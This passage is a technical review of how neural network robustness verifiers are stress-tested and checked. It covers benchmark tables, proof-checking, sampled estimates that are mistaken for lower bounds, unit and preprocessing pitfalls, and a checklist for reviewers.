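*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds networks whose correct verification result follows from their design. In one design, pairs of neurons compute ReLU(s + b) and ReLU(s + c) from the same number s, with b larger than c. The first output is never smaller than the second, so a score that sums these differences and adds a positive constant is always positive. A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately cannot account for the ordering of their outputs. If s lies between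 −1 and 1, b = 0.1 and c = −0.1, separate bounds allow a difference as low as −0.9.

They gave 225 robust instances to five verifiers, with ten minutes for each.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly "not robust" | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
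| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerances and report that setting the radius to 0.999 times the exact value produced some of them.

The known answers are not all equally certain. For 22 polynomial networks, the label is based on a numerical search that started from 50 random points and found no boundary point in the ball. This failed attack does not prove robustness.

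Robust instances also cannot expose false certificates, the more dangerous error, because a tool that certified everything would score 225 out of 225 on them. Troxell and colleagues found a false certificate only when they tested instances with a radius just above the exact one. To prove robustness, a verifier must show that no rival class can win, but one tool returned only the result for the last rival it checked. In the earlier three-class linear example, class 2 can win at radius 0.5 and class 3 cannot, so a tool with this bug would wrongly certify the input if it checked class 3 last. The developers have since fixed the bug.

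### Proofs that another program can check

Testing a tool on problems with known answers can reveal bugs but cannot show that it has none. The alternative is to check each result. Checking a counterexample only requires running the network on it once, but checking a certificate requires a written proof.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the verifier Marabou that writes such proofs. Each proof is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem by switching neurons on or off. At each leaf the remaining conditions are linear, and the proof lists the numbers to multiply them by so that they add up to a contradiction.

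In the two-neuron network from the previous sections, consider the leaf where both neurons are active, for the input (1, 0) and radius 0.9. An adversarial example or a tie there would have to satisfy 2 − 2x₂ ≤ 0, and every point in the ball satisfies x₂ ≤ 0.9. Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives 2 ≤ 1.8, which is impossible. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it only has to repeat such sums and confirm that the leaves cover every case.

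The drawback is that the proofs can be large. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the average proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers, and the verifier ran out of memory on 57 of 180 problems. Many of these lists support intermediate results that the final proof never uses. Removing them cut the average to about 53,000 lists and the checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but verification took 11% longer. The simplest version of the method eliminated the memory failures, although 29 problems then reached the five-hour limit.

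On an image classifier with 1,750 neurons, finding a proof took 1,278 seconds and checking it took 1,633 seconds. Trimming reduced the checking time to 266 seconds. Networks of this size are small compared with those that the leading verifiers handle without writing proofs. The proofs assume real arithmetic, so checking them catches errors in the verifier but not rounding errors in the deployed network.

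### When an estimate passes for a lower bound

Some numbers look like certified radii but are not guaranteed lower bounds. The best-known example is the 2018 CLEVER score. Like other Lipschitz methods, it divides the score gap by the steepest slope in the ball, but it estimates that slope from a random sample of points. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) repeats Ian Goodfellow's 2018 objection that CLEVER is an empirical estimate of a lower bound, so in general it is not a certificate.

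A sample can miss a short, steep drop. Consider the one-dimensional score

f(x) = 1 − 200 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 200 ReLU(x − 0.51).

Suppose a network classifies a number x by the sign of its output, which is 1 up to x = 0.5, falls linearly to −1 at x = 0.51, and stays there. At the input 0, the robust radius is 0.505. If we sample slopes at 100 random points between −1 and 1, there is a 61% chance that all of them miss the drop. Every sampled slope is then zero, which suggests that no perturbation changes the class. The true maximum slope is 200, and using it gives a certified radius of 0.005, which is valid but far smaller than the robust radius.

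More samples make such a miss less likely, but the estimate is still not a guarantee. Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but it has a proven limit on how often its certificates fail.

The same mistake can occur in an otherwise sound method. Lipschitz certificates require the spectral norm of each layer. Power iteration, a common way to compute it, approaches the true value from below, so Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above.

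The earlier two-stage linear classifier shows the difference. Its first stage turns (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁, 4x₂), so its spectral norm is 4, and the robust radius at the input (0.5, 0.75) is 0.5. Starting from the direction (0.8, 0.6), power iteration gives 3.39, then 3.67, then 3.87. If we stop at the first value, the certified radius is 2.5/(3.39 × √2), or about 0.521, which is too large. The second value gives 0.482, which is correct only because bounding the stages separately overestimates the classifier's sensitivity by a larger factor than power iteration underestimates the spectral norm. Gram iteration gives 5, then 4.28, then 4.05. These are all upper bounds on the spectral norm, so we can stop at any step.

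### What the certificate covers

A correct certificate can still support the wrong claim if its radius and the threat are measured in different units. The MNIST radius of 333.6 becomes 1.31 when the pixels run from 0 to 1. For the HIGGS data, Murray states the radius in standardized units, where each measurement is divided by its own standard deviation, so the same change in those units corresponds to different amounts of change in the original measurements.

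Preprocessing can also change the radius that a certificate guarantees. If a system divides each pixel by 0.25 before passing the image to the network, distances grow by a factor of four, so a certified radius of 0.5 at the network's input guarantees a radius of only 0.125 in the original image. When a step such as resizing has no simple scale factor, the certifier should treat it as part of the network.

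Whether a known failure matters can depend on which inputs the system accepts. The perturbations that Jin and colleagues found generally lead to fractional pixel values, which a system that accepts only 8-bit images would never receive. Such a system could receive the images behind the false certificates on Murray's tampered networks, because both images in every pair are 8-bit.

A certificate is computed for one exact model and may not hold if that model changes. If the constant term of the classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 changes from −2 to −2.1, the robust radius at (0.5, 0.75) falls from 0.5 to 0.48, so an old certificate for radius 0.49 is now false. A model needs a new certificate, or a proof that the old one has enough margin, after retraining, weight compression or a change in numerical precision.

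### Does certified robustness imply security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that it does not yet. One reason is that a tampered input can have a certificate too, like the input the attacker moved from 1 to 6 in the earlier example. They add that certificates don't cover other threats, such as hidden behaviour planted during training or theft of the model. They warn that operators may drop other protections because of the word "guarantee", leaving "more security theater than actual security".

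They also argue that certificates can help attackers. Someone who knows the certified radius knows where adversarial examples cannot be, and can search elsewhere. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate does not make a whole system secure, but they accept the narrower guarantee that the prediction stays the same if an attacker's changes stay within the certified distance. This guarantee is useful when something outside the network keeps the attacker within that distance, and much less useful when the limit is only a convenient assumption.

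Whether publishing certificates helps attackers depends on what they already know. Anyone who has the network can run the certifier, so keeping the certificates secret does not protect against them. Secrecy may matter for an online service that would otherwise return a radius with every prediction to people who cannot see the network. But outsiders cannot check certificates they are not allowed to see. Publishing certified accuracy on a test set reveals much less than publishing a radius for each input.

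### A checklist for reviewers

Checks 6 to 8 require running software, and the others mostly require reading and judgment.

1. Write down the claim: the network, the inputs, the norm, the radius in the units of the raw input, and the treatment of ties. If one of these is missing, there is nothing definite to check.
2. Compare the certified model with the deployed one, including the weights, the preprocessing and the numerical precision. For randomized smoothing, confirm that the deployed system adds the noise and takes the vote.
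3. Find the proof of sufficiency and check that its assumptions fit this network and this norm.
4. For every computed quantity in the proof, ask which direction of error is safe. Slopes and spectral norms must be upper bounds, and score gaps must be lower bounds. Reject sampled maxima and unfinished iterations that approach from the wrong side.
5. Ask how the method handles rounding, first in the certifier and then in the deployed network. If it covers only the first, the claim is about an idealized network and should be worded that way. Insist on more if the network comes from someone you do not trust.
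6. Run the verifier on problems with known answers. Include inputs that are not robust, with radii just above the exact one, because only these can expose false certificates.
7. Attack the certified inputs on the deployed system, at the full certified radius. One success refutes a deterministic certificate. For smoothing, repeat the vote with many more samples before concluding anything.
8. If a single result carries a lot of weight and the network is small enough, ask for a proof and check it with a separate program.
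9. Compare the certified changes with what an attacker could really do, and list the threats that need other protection.
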